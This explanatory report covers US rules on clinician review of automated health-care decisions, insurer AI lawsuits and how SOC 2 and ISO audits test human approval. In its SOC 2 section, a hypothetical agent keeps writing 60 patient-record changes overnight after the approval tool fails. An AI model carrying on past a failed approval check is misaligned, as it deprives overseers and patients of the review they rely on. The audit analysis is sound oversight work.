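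None of this is law yet, and the present rule stays in force until HHS finishes. HHS had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026, but McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that HHS has reclassified the project as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) warns that the new date, July 2027, is only a projection. HHS received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. One continuing dispute is over vague technical standards. EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), a November post from a trade body for makers of medical record software, criticizes the proposal for citing "authoritative sources" without naming them.

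### What the regulator enforces

HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) is concentrating on basic security. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* lists the subjects of its recent cases as risk analysis, security measures, suppliers, staff training and known vulnerabilities. Paubox's *HHS pushes final HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027* reports that OCR has extended its enforcement initiative from risk analysis to risk management. OCR therefore expects organisations to act on the risks they find. If a hospital finds in its risk analysis that an agent can overwrite medication lists, it should be able to show what it did about the risk.

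In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million to settle a case involving the records of 115,143 people. Someone had used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's practice every day for a year, which exposed the records of about 80,000 of those people. The group had policies on access but did not regularly review activity in the systems concerned, even though its own risk analyses had identified this weakness for several years.

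In a newer case, attackers used software to try passwords stolen from other websites on customer accounts at Warby Parker, an American glasses retailer. The breach affected nearly 200,000 people. In 2025, HHS announced a $1.5 million penalty after finding that the company had not carried out an adequate risk analysis and had no procedures for regularly reviewing system activity.

A breach may cost more than the penalty. The average health care breach costs $6.64 million, according to IBM's 2026 survey, as summarised in Saul Ewing's *Three Healthcare Cybersecurity Items*. Organisations therefore have a strong financial reason to check their logs for intruders, but HIPAA gives them much less reason to check for wrong entries by authorised software, which are not on Clark Hill's list.

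### Consumer health assistants

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of its chatbot where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. The same month, Anthropic introduced similar connections for paying Claude users in the United States. HIPAA usually doesn't cover these services, because the company is not a covered entity and works for the user, not for a hospital or insurer.

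HIPAA can apply to the same technology when a different organization offers it. Amazon's clinic chain, One Medical, also launched an assistant in January 2026. One Medical is a health care provider, so HIPAA protects the health information its patients give the assistant. OpenAI sells hospitals a separate service and signs business associate contracts with them.

| Who offers the assistant | Does HIPAA protect the patient's information in it? |
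|---|---|
| A hospital, using a software company as its supplier | Yes, and both organisations have duties |
| A health insurer, for its members | Yes |
| A technology company, directly to the public | Usually not |
| A technology company, after the user imports a hospital record | Usually not, although the hospital's own copy remains protected |
| A clinic that takes only cash and sends no standard electronic transactions | No, unless it works for an organisation that HIPAA covers |

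More records will probably move into these services from July 2027, when covered entities must provide an electronic copy through a patient's chosen health app if they can readily do so. OCR's director, Paula Stannard, said she was "convinced" the new rule would improve data sharing (Hughes, 2026, *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*). Once the copy reaches a consumer app, the user must generally rely on the company's promises, consumer protection law and state privacy laws. Those laws may require consent or notice of a breach, but they generally don't require a person to check what the assistant tells the user.

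Extending HIPAA to these companies would give users stronger security and a legal right to see their records, but it would do less to protect them from bad advice. If an assistant misread a blood test and told a user not to worry, HIPAA would require the company to log access to the test and review its logs, but not to have a clinician read the answer.

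## When must a clinician, and not software, decide a patient's case in the United States?

In the United States, a health insurer must usually have a clinician make any decision to refuse payment for care on medical grounds, but software alone may generally approve payment. These requirements come from insurance law and state laws on medical practice. HIPAA adds little because, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains, it permits these checks as part of payment.

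The rules depend on who insures the patient. When a surgeon requests coverage for a knee operation, software may read the request first, whether the patient has a private Medicare plan, traditional Medicare, or a California health plan. Each type of coverage has a different rule for when a clinician must also read the request.

### Private Medicare plans

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. More than half of its beneficiaries belong to Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a largely fixed amount per member, so an insurer generally keeps more of the money when it pays for less care.

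Under 42 CFR 422.566, if the grandmother's insurer expects to refuse all or part of a request as medically unnecessary, a physician or other appropriate health professional must review the decision before the insurer issues it. A partial refusal would be, for example, paying for 12 days in a nursing facility when her surgeon asked for 20. The reviewer needs a current, unrestricted licence and knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

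A neighbouring rule, 42 CFR 422.101, requires the insurer to consider the patient's medical history, physician's recommendations and clinical notes when making the decision, and to follow Medicare's coverage criteria. If those criteria are incomplete, the insurer may add its own, but only if it publishes them with the supporting evidence.

Insurers asked whether they could still use algorithms under these rules. They can, according to CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), a memo from the agency that runs Medicare, but with several limits:

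- Software may not decide coverage from a larger data set instead of the patient's own history, her physician's recommendations or her notes.
- A predicted length of stay may not be the sole basis for ending nursing care. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.
- An algorithm alone may not be the basis for refusing a hospital admission or downgrading it to an observation stay.
- AI may not shift the published criteria over time or apply unpublished ones.

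The limit on predicted stays is the most useful to patients because it requires new information about the individual. The memo doesn't specify who must reassess the patient or whether anyone must see them, so an insurer might rely on the latest therapy notes.

If a patient appeals an insurer's refusal to pay for care, a physician who took no part in the refusal must reconsider it. If the insurer still refuses, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. Patients have a faster appeal when an insurer stops paying for a stay in a nursing facility, and in that appeal the insurer must prove that its decision is correct.

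These rules remain in force. In November 2024, CMS proposed adding one on AI that would have required insurers to ensure that automated systems provide services equitably, but it left this out of the rule it adopted in April 2025.

### The WISeR pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), should run until the end of 2031. Private technology companies review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and some keyhole surgery for arthritic knees.

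A Medicare patient's surgeon can send a request and supporting records to the company that reviews requests for Medicare. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) allows the company's software to approve the request alone, but requires a human clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. The surgeon can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The surgeon can also operate without approval and bill Medicare, but risks not being paid.

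When CMS (2025) announced the pilot, it promised that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision to refuse. The application document calls for "rigorous clinical oversight" of refusals but does not specify how much of the file the clinician must read or how long the review should take.

The clinician also works for a company that earns money from refusals. CMS pays each company a share of the spending it prevents, roughly as follows:

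*payment per refusal = share of savings × average claim × (1 − usual refusal rate)*

The last term removes savings that Medicare's ordinary contractors would have made anyway. If the share were 10%, the average claim $5,000 and the usual refusal rate 3%, the company would earn $485 for a refusal and nothing for an approval.

CMS has tried to limit the incentive. It takes back the company's payment if the surgeon operates anyway and wins an appeal over the bill. If the surgeon resubmits the request, CMS can hold the payment for up to a year to see whether the refusal stands. It also audits decisions and pays less to companies with poor quality scores. These measures work best when somebody contests the refusal. If the surgeon gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company will normally keep the $485, although an audit could still lower its score.

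Early records from the pilot show more about delays than about the quality of review. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them by suing CMS. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. CMS told Virtix Health, in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters, but replied that the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review.

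In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) wrote for EFF that the records showed widespread delays and denials, along with reports of patient harm. Hanson is more cautious about the letters, which do not establish that patients lost care they needed. In *Delays, tech failures abound in CMS' WISeR AI prior auth pilot*, the trade journalist Muoio (2026) noted that even approvals came late. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks. The sample is small and hospitals have their own reasons to dislike the pilot, but CMS's letters make the complaint about delays believable.

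Federal officials defend advance approval as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice launching the WISeR pilot to Congress first, because the notice substantially affects the rights of patients and providers. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding, but the bill stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, which gives legislators another opportunity to end the pilot.

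### California's SB 1120

California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, applies to health plans and insurers that use AI, an algorithm or other software to judge medical necessity. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

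California already required a qualified professional to make these refusals. SB 1120 makes explicit that software cannot replace that professional, and it also regulates the software. The tool must use the patient's own clinical information and may not rely solely on a group dataset. It must not discriminate or harm the patient. The insurer must periodically review the tool's performance, describe its use in written policies and let the state inspect it.

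The statute is less clear about approvals, but the better reading is that software may approve treatment and only a professional may refuse it. The sentence reserving determinations of medical necessity to professionals would, if read alone, stop software from approving the daughter's knee surgery. But the preceding provisions set conditions for how the tool "bases its determination", which would make little sense if the tool could never make one.

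SB 1120 also leaves out many Californians. If the daughter's employer pays its workers' medical bills itself and hires an insurer only to process them, federal law generally prevents the state from regulating the plan. About two-thirds of Americans with employer coverage are in such plans. Federal rules require these plans to consult a health professional when someone appeals a refusal based on medical judgement, but not before the first refusal, so a worker may have to appeal to get a professional's review.

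### Laws in other states

Other states have since written their own rules, and some of them concern treatment instead of payment.

| Law | When a person must act | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1188 (2025) | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment | Review all records created with AI, following the state medical board's standards, and tell the patient about the AI |
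| Arizona HB 2175 (2025) | An insurer wants to refuse care as medically unnecessary | A medical director reviews each refusal personally, with independent medical judgement |
| Illinois's therapy law (2025) | A therapist uses AI to draft a treatment plan | Review and approve the plan |

Texas's rule applies whatever the outcome. If AI reads a scan and drafts a report showing nothing wrong, the doctor must still review it. It is less clear whether the duty covers software that only writes up a conversation between doctor and patient, because the section concerns AI used "for diagnostic purposes". Many doctors will need an answer, because 81% of physicians who responded to a 2026 American Medical Association survey used AI professionally, according to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026). A separate Texas law bars the use of automated systems to make an insurer's refusal decisions, even partly.

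Arizona's law took effect in July 2026. It does not mention AI, but it prohibits the medical director from relying solely on a recommendation from any other source, which would include software.

Utah, by contrast, announced a pilot in January 2026 in which a company's AI renews certain routine prescriptions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and after that the software renews them without a doctor. A bill in Congress would let AI qualify as a prescriber nationally, but Chambers reports that the bill has not left committee.

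A presidential order of December 2025 set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order does not itself cancel any of these laws, so insurers and doctors must still comply with them.

### The duty to look for discrimination

A federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, also requires health programmes that receive federal money, including most hospitals and many insurers, to supervise their clinical software. They may not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use those characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

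The rule covers paper charts as well as AI. If a hospital finds that its formula for kidney function adjusts for race, it can switch to one that does not, and nobody has to review each patient's result. The duty to investigate is limited to tools that measure a protected characteristic. Software that uses postcodes can disadvantage Black patients without recording anyone's race. The general ban on discrimination still applies, but the hospital has no specific duty under this rule to look for the problem.

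In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the part of the wider regulation that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but left in place the duty to examine decision tools. In August 2026 Chambers still listed that duty as a current requirement, but described the administration's enforcement priorities as uncertain.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system that the insurer Cigna called PxDx, for "procedure to diagnosis". The software checked each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for a given test or procedure. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor to refuse. According to internal documents the reporters obtained, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending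 an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said that the doctors signed refusals in batches and did not open patients' files.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests by matching codes, and does not use AI. It also said the check happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. This last point is fair and distinguishes PxDx from a refusal of surgery in advance, but the patient may still have to pay for the test.

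Patients sued in California, alleging that Cigna's doctors had not really reviewed their claims. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case but let others continue. He held that the patients had plausibly alleged a breach of their plans, under which a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish how long any doctor spent on a claim. It does suggest that a doctor's signature alone may not be enough when an insurer promises a doctor's decision.

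If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, simple code matching may give the same answer as a doctor who reads the whole file. But the code might be wrong, or the notes might contain a second diagnosis that justifies the test, and the doctor can discover this only by opening the file.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in Minnesota. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The families alleged that the company had used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying too early, while patients were still receiving care. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. His family allegedly paid for about a year of care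 after the insurer stopped.

UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool, nH Predict, to make coverage decisions. It said the tool helps staff tell families and providers what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The families' best-known claim is that the tool has a 90% error rate. They base it on the share of refusals that were reversed on appeal, but by their own account only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 10,000 refusals, that would be 20 appeals and 18 reversals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals. The reversals do suggest that the company's first review missed clear mistakes.

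A Senate subcommittee provided firmer evidence from company documents in October 2024. It found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company automated more of its reviews. The increase does not prove that nH Predict caused the refusals or that they were wrong.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. It let the families pursue breach of contract and a related claim because, as Chambers explains, these depended on policy language promising that clinical staff would make coverage decisions. The court later ordered broad disclosure about the algorithm and its use. The families can use that disclosure to find out who made the decisions, but neither ruling determined whether software did.

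In both disputes, the patients' strongest argument came from the insurer's own documents. Many insurers make similar statements. Under Arkansas Health & Wellness's policy, for example, only "appropriate practitioners" may issue refusals on medical grounds. An insurer could remove such a promise from its contracts, but a Medicare Advantage plan would still have to obey the federal rule on clinician review. CMS would then be mainly responsible for enforcing that rule.

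### What software may still decide

The table shows whether a clinician must act before each outcome under the main insurance rules.

| What happens to the request | Medicare Advantage | WISeR | California's SB 1120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer or contractor approves it | No | No | Probably not |
| It refuses on medical grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It refuses for another reason | Generally no | Yes | Generally no |
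| It does not answer in time | No | No | Not expressly, but software may not delay care on medical grounds |

Leaving approvals to software is easy to defend because a doctor has already examined the patient and asked for the treatment, and a fast approval spares the patient a wait. In a Massachusetts pilot that CMS cites, an insurer's AI tool could process 88% of requests for hip and knee procedures in real time. Wrongful approvals can lead to pointless surgery and wasted money. By one estimate, traditional Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on care of little value in 2022. Insurers can look for wrongful approvals by checking samples, without delaying every patient.

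Refusals for other reasons are harder to defend. CMS accepts that a Medicare Advantage plan may refuse care because a clinic is outside its network or nobody asked for approval in advance. The federal rule on clinician review does not cover these refusals, but software can get them wrong too, for instance by using an outdated list of clinics. The patient can appeal, but may not know that software was involved. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), from an advocacy group, describes parents in this position. Their insurer refuses to pay for their child's treatment, and they do not know that an AI system picked out the claim.

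Few of the rules that require a clinician to decide specify how thorough the review must be. California lists what the reviewer must consider and Arizona requires independent judgement, but neither sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Medicare Advantage insurers must base decisions on the patient's history and notes, which resembles the European test that a reviewer consider the relevant data. A doctor who signs a refusal in 1.2 seconds could hardly have read those notes, but a patient or regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove it. In the UnitedHealth case, a court ordered the company to disclose how it used its software only after families sued.

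## What do SOC 2 and ISO audits ask about human review, and how is it tested?

Neither SOC 2 nor the ISO standards on privacy and AI require a person to review each decision that a company's software makes. A company can list such a review among its controls, and a SOC 2 auditor will then test whether it took place. The test gives customers fairly good evidence that reviewers gave the required approvals, but little evidence that they carefully read what they approved.

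### How a SOC 2 examination works

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's description of its system and on whether its controls meet the Trust Services Criteria. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) adopted the criteria after inviting public comment, according to the institute's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020).

Each criterion describes a result, and the company decides how to achieve it. For example, one criterion requires a company to grant and remove access according to people's roles. The company might use software that closes accounts when staff leave, or have a manager check a list every month. The auditor tests whichever control the company chose.

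Under each criterion, the AICPA lists "points of focus" that a company might consider. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company does not need a control for every point if its controls materially meet the criterion. The AICPA last revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (EY (2022)). The criteria date from 2017, well before companies began selling software agents.

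In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether they operated effectively over a period, often a year, and lists the tests and their results. The ANS report is Type 2 and covers August 2024 to July 2025. A customer who wants to know whether people really review an agent's work needs a Type 2 report, because a company could obtain a Type 1 report when its reviewers had barely started.

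The company also chooses how much of its business the report covers. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023), an examination can cover the whole organisation or a single subsidiary or division. A hospital should therefore check that the report covers the agent it is buying, not just the supplier's older products.

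Auditors never use the term "SOC 2 compliance" in SOC 2 examinations, though suppliers often advertise it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A SOC 2 report contains an opinion and, if it is Type 2, a long table of tests. The customer has to decide whether the results are good enough.

### Where a reviewer fits into the criteria

Several criteria give a company a reason to involve a person in automated decisions, but none requires a person to approve them. In the table, CC stands for "common criteria", which apply regardless of which subjects the company has chosen.

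| Criteria | What the company must do | How a person might supervise an agent |
|---|---|---|
| CC4, monitoring of controls | Evaluate whether its controls work, and report weaknesses to those who can correct them | A manager checks each month whether reviewers approved the changes they should have |
| CC6, access | Authorise access and limit it | Someone decides which records the agent may open and what it may write |
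| CC7, system operations | Detect anomalies and respond to incidents | Staff investigate an alert that the agent has altered 900 records in an hour |
| CC8, changes | Authorise, test and approve changes to the system | An engineer approves a new version of the model before release |
| Processing integrity | Process data completely, accurately and on time, to the company's own specifications | A nurse compares a proposed change with the letter it came from |
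| Privacy | Keep personal information accurate, correct it and resolve complaints | An employee reconsiders an entry that a patient disputes |

The first four groups mostly lead to system supervision. The staff who investigate the alert under CC7 do much the same work as those who review logs under HIPAA, and they may never read a patient's file. CC8 covers changes to data as well as software, but auditors normally apply it to changes in the system itself, such as a new release or a correction an engineer makes directly in the database. An auditor might accept a nurse's approval as a control under CC8, but would be unlikely to require it.

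Prior review fits most naturally under processing integrity, but the company may prefer an automatic check, such as one that rejects any dose outside the normal range. The privacy criteria come closest to review on request because they require the company to have a process for handling complaints and disputes. They do not require a person to make the decision, though an employee usually reads the complaint.

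Both groups are optional. ATPI (2025), a business travel company, left them out, as ANS did, and had its booking system examined only for security and availability.

### Testing a nurse's approvals

Suppose a company sells hospitals an agent that reads letters from other clinics and proposes changes to patients' records. The company lists this control: "A licensed nurse approves each change before the agent writes it to the record." It employs the nurses itself. Its Type 2 report covers processing integrity for the year to September 2026.

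The auditor first needs a complete list of the changes, called the population. A list from the tool in which nurses record their approvals may leave out any change that bypassed the tool, and the control will look perfect. A better source is the log of everything the agent wrote to the records. The auditor can watch an employee extract the list, then compare its total with a separate count from the database. In this example, the list contains 50,000 changes.

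The auditor then selects a sample, commonly 25 items when a control operates many times a day, though professional standards leave the number to the auditor's judgement. For each of the 25 changes, the auditor looks up who approved it and when, and checks that the approval came before the agent wrote to the record and that the approver held a nursing licence at the time.

Of the 25 changes, 24 complied with the control, which requires approval before a change is made. In the remaining case, the agent added a penicillin allergy to a record at 2.14 a.m., and a nurse approved it at 7.30 a.m. This is an exception, even though the allergy was real and the patient was not harmed.

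The company explains that its approval tool failed overnight and the agent carried on without it. A good auditor will look for evidence of this, such as the incident log, and ask whether it happened on other nights. If the log shows one failure, during which the agent made 60 changes, the auditor may examine more changes from that night and from the rest of the year.

The effect on the report depends on what the auditor finds:

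- If the failure was isolated and nurses checked all 60 changes the next morning, the auditor may conclude that the company still met the criterion. The opinion stays unqualified, meaning that it contains no reservations.
- If the tool failed every week and nobody noticed, the auditor will probably qualify the opinion, stating that the company met the criteria except for this one.
- If similar failures affected much of the system, the auditor may give an adverse opinion, which means that the controls did not meet the criteria.

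In all three cases, the table of tests should show the exception. In the first case, customers who read only the opinion will miss it. The company can add its own explanation, as ANS does in a section for management's responses at the end of its report, but auditors do not normally give an opinion on these responses.

### How much a sample of 25 can show

A sample with no exceptions is weaker evidence than it may seem. If a proportion *p* of all changes lacked prior approval, the chance that 25 randomly chosen changes would include none of them is:

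*chance of a clean sample = (1 − p)²⁵*

If 5% of the changes lacked approval (2,500 in this example), a sample of 25 would still contain no exceptions 28% of the time. At 10%, it would contain none about 7% of the time. If the auditor finds no exceptions in the sample, they can be 90% confident only that fewer than about 9% of all the changes lacked approval. With one exception, that limit rises to about 15%.

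Auditors usually have evidence that this calculation leaves out, because they have also examined how the tool works, who can alter it and whether managers check it. They also do not have to use statistics to reach an opinion. But a hospital that needs nearly every change to have prior approval should not rely on the sample alone. It could ask the supplier to compare every entry in the log with the approvals, which software can do in minutes.

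The approvals are also less reliable if the wrong people can log in. In EY's *13th annual SOC reporting conference highlights*, a survey of more than 2,000 reports found that 40% of SOC 2 deviations concerned logical access, meaning people's accounts and permissions. If a nurse's account stays open after she leaves, someone else could use it to approve changes in her name. An auditor might catch this by comparing the approvals with the staff list.

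### Approval without careful reading

Suppose another of the 25 changes raised a patient's dose from 5 mg to 50 mg because the agent misread a letter, and a nurse approved it after two seconds. The change passes the test because a licensed nurse approved it before the agent wrote it, which is all the company promised. An auditor who noticed hundreds of two-second approvals might question whether the control was suitable, but the control's wording doesn't require anyone to measure the time.

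The company could promise more, and the auditor would then have more to test.

| The control as the company words it | What the auditor can inspect | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse approves each change | Names, licences and times | The right kind of person approved the change in time |
| A nurse compares each change with the letter and records a reason | The letter, the change and the reason | The recorded reasons fit the letters in the sample |
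| A second nurse rechecks 100 changes a month without seeing the first nurse's decision, and a manager acts on the errors | The monthly results, the manager's response and some of the letters | The company measures how often its reviewers miss errors |

The last control is the most informative, but a supplier has little incentive to adopt it because a more demanding control is easier to fail and customers will see any exceptions. A hospital that wants this control should put it in the contract and ask the supplier to include it in the next examination.

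KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) advises customers to look for tests in which the auditor inspected evidence, observed the work or repeated it. It warns against relying heavily on "inquiry", which means asking staff what they do. For the dose change, repeating the work would mean reading the letter and comparing the two numbers. The auditor could do this without medical training, but would need a clinician's help to judge a more complicated case.

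KPMG also criticises the "test of one", in which an auditor examines a single example. One security alert proves that the company has an alert system, but not that staff dealt with alerts throughout the year. Similarly, one approval would not prove that the nurses carried out their reviews all year.

A small test is easier to justify when software enforces the rule. If the program blocks every change that lacks approval, an auditor may try one unapproved change and see whether the program stops it, since the same code should give the same result each time. But the auditor must also establish that the code was running all year. In a similar example from KPMG, about settings that protect a company's program code, a weak auditor confirms that the protection is on, while a better one asks whether anyone could have turned it off and how the company would know. In the nurse example, the block failed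 for one night, and a test the next afternoon would have missed the failure.

### When the hospital employs the nurse

Many suppliers would instead write that "customers are responsible for reviewing changes before they accept them." Auditors call this a complementary user entity control, a control that the customer must operate for the supplier's own controls to meet the criteria. The supplier has to list such controls in its description, usually in a table that is easy to overlook.

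This puts the human review outside the scope of the audit. The supplier's auditor assumes that customers do their part and does not visit the hospital to check. The supplier can still receive an unqualified opinion even if the hospital's nurses click "accept" without reading, or the hospital never assigned anyone to the review.

Some division of this kind is unavoidable, because only the hospital can decide which of its nurses are qualified, and it may reasonably want its own staff to approve changes to its records. But each side may assume the other is reviewing. Before the hospital turns the agent on, it should name an employee responsible for each customer control in the SOC 2 report. It should also check that the report agrees with the contract and the sales brochure, because a supplier could advertise "human-reviewed updates" and leave the customer to do the review.

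If the agent runs on another company's AI model, the supplier can exclude that company's controls from its report and state which controls it expects that company to have. The hospital would then need the model company's own report, if it has one, to learn how that company approves and tests new versions.

### How audit firms apply the criteria to AI

SOC 2 has no separate criteria for AI, so audit firms fit it into the existing ones. Baker Tilly suggests adding AI controls throughout. A company would approve its training data, test models for accuracy and bias before using them, record each new version and monitor the outputs for errors. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies, starts with when AI is relevant to an examination, for instance because it affects what the company has promised its customers. On this basis, an auditor could leave out an agent that drafts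 the company's marketing emails but would have to consider one that edits patient records. KPMG also covers the audit team's competence, which is sensible because an accountant who does not understand how a model can fail will struggle to choose the right tests.

Neither firm's list includes a person who approves individual outputs. Both are mainly about supervising the system.

These firms sell the examinations they describe, and they overstate some of their claims. Baker Tilly presents SOC reporting on AI as a way to strengthen confidence in automated decision-making. This claim is reasonable only if the report covers processing integrity and the audited company has listed controls over its model's outputs.

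Baker Tilly thought the AICPA's informal guidance might change how firms apply the criteria even if the criteria stayed the same, whereas KPMG expected new criteria. The AICPA has since proposed them. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the October draft would merge overlapping criteria, drop some that are no longer needed and add requirements elsewhere. New points of focus would cover AI governance, model monitoring, manipulated prompts, poisoned data and the risks of automated decision-making.

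The last of these is the first sign that SOC 2 may deal with automated decisions directly. But it is a point of focus, so a company could presumably meet the criterion in another way. For example, a company that identified the risk of wrong medication entries could respond with a monthly error report, without involving a nurse. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier. Most reports that customers read in 2027 will therefore still use the present criteria.

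In November, the AICPA also began consulting on what companies must include when they describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Changing these requirements could help customers more than adding another point of focus. If a supplier had to state which actions its software takes without a person's approval, a hospital could see before signing whether it needed to provide its own reviewers.

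The AICPA is developing a separate AI assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification is still a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. It is too early to tell how closely it will examine human approval.

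### Auditors and the vendors of compliance software

A test of the nurse's approvals is only useful if the auditor is free to report the results. Dozens of vendors now sell software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2. It collects evidence from a company's systems and shows the state of its controls on a dashboard, so the company doesn't have to send its auditor dozens of screenshots. However, some vendors promise a report within weeks or even hours, and the Journal of Accountancy describes accountants' concern that this encourages superficial work.

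Most of these vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the opinion, so they refer their customers to accountants. An accountant who gets most of their clients from one vendor has a financial reason to keep that vendor happy. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* identifies several contract terms that could threaten an auditor's independence or ability to follow professional standards:

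- The vendor sells the examination as part of a package and sets the auditor's fee.
- It imposes a deadline without regard to how much evidence the auditor needs.
- It has a right to sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client.
- It charges the auditor for access to the evidence.
- The auditor may not criticise the vendor, even when the client needs to know about a problem.

If safeguards cannot reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level, the auditor should decline the work. The AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) also warns about these arrangements. According to Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026), the auditor has to control the scope, timing, evidence and conclusions.

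A second risk is that the auditor relies on the vendor's dashboard and tests too little. In the nurse example, the dashboard might show the approval setting as "on" for the whole year, because the setting stayed on when the tool failed. An auditor who copied that result into the report would miss the change made at 2.14 a.m. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* also reports that some vendors' websites have listed auditors who did not appear to be licensed accounting firms, which most US states require for this work.

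Accountants in the US check the work of other accounting firms in a process called peer review. In May 2026, the AICPA told peer reviewers to look more closely at SOC 2 work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who sees signs of trouble may compare about five of a firm's examinations. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the firm did not follow professional standards. Testing a sample of 25 is therefore suspicious if the firm does it for every client, though it is fine when the firm chose that number based on a judgement about the particular company.

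Many of the critics work for established firms that compete with the cheaper ones, and the vendors reply that they make SOC 2 more affordable and accessible. The critics' best argument comes from Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman, who says that some firms' reports are the same apart from the client's logo. A hospital with several suppliers could check this in an afternoon by comparing their reports.

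### ISO/IEC 27701 and automated decisions

For an ISO certificate, an auditor examines a company's policies and records, interviews staff and samples their work. The company must correct any serious failure before receiving the certificate, which normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Customers usually see only the certificate and its scope, not a table of tests like the one in a SOC 2 Type 2 report, so they may never learn that the auditor found unapproved changes.

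ISO/IEC 27701 covers the management of personal data. The first edition, from 2019, extended the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Since the 2025 edition, a company can be certified for privacy management alone.

The standard includes a control on automated decisions. A controller must identify and address its obligations to people, including legal ones, when it makes decisions about them based solely on automated processing. The guidance mentions that some countries require organisations to inform people, allow objections or provide human intervention. The 2025 edition keeps this control.

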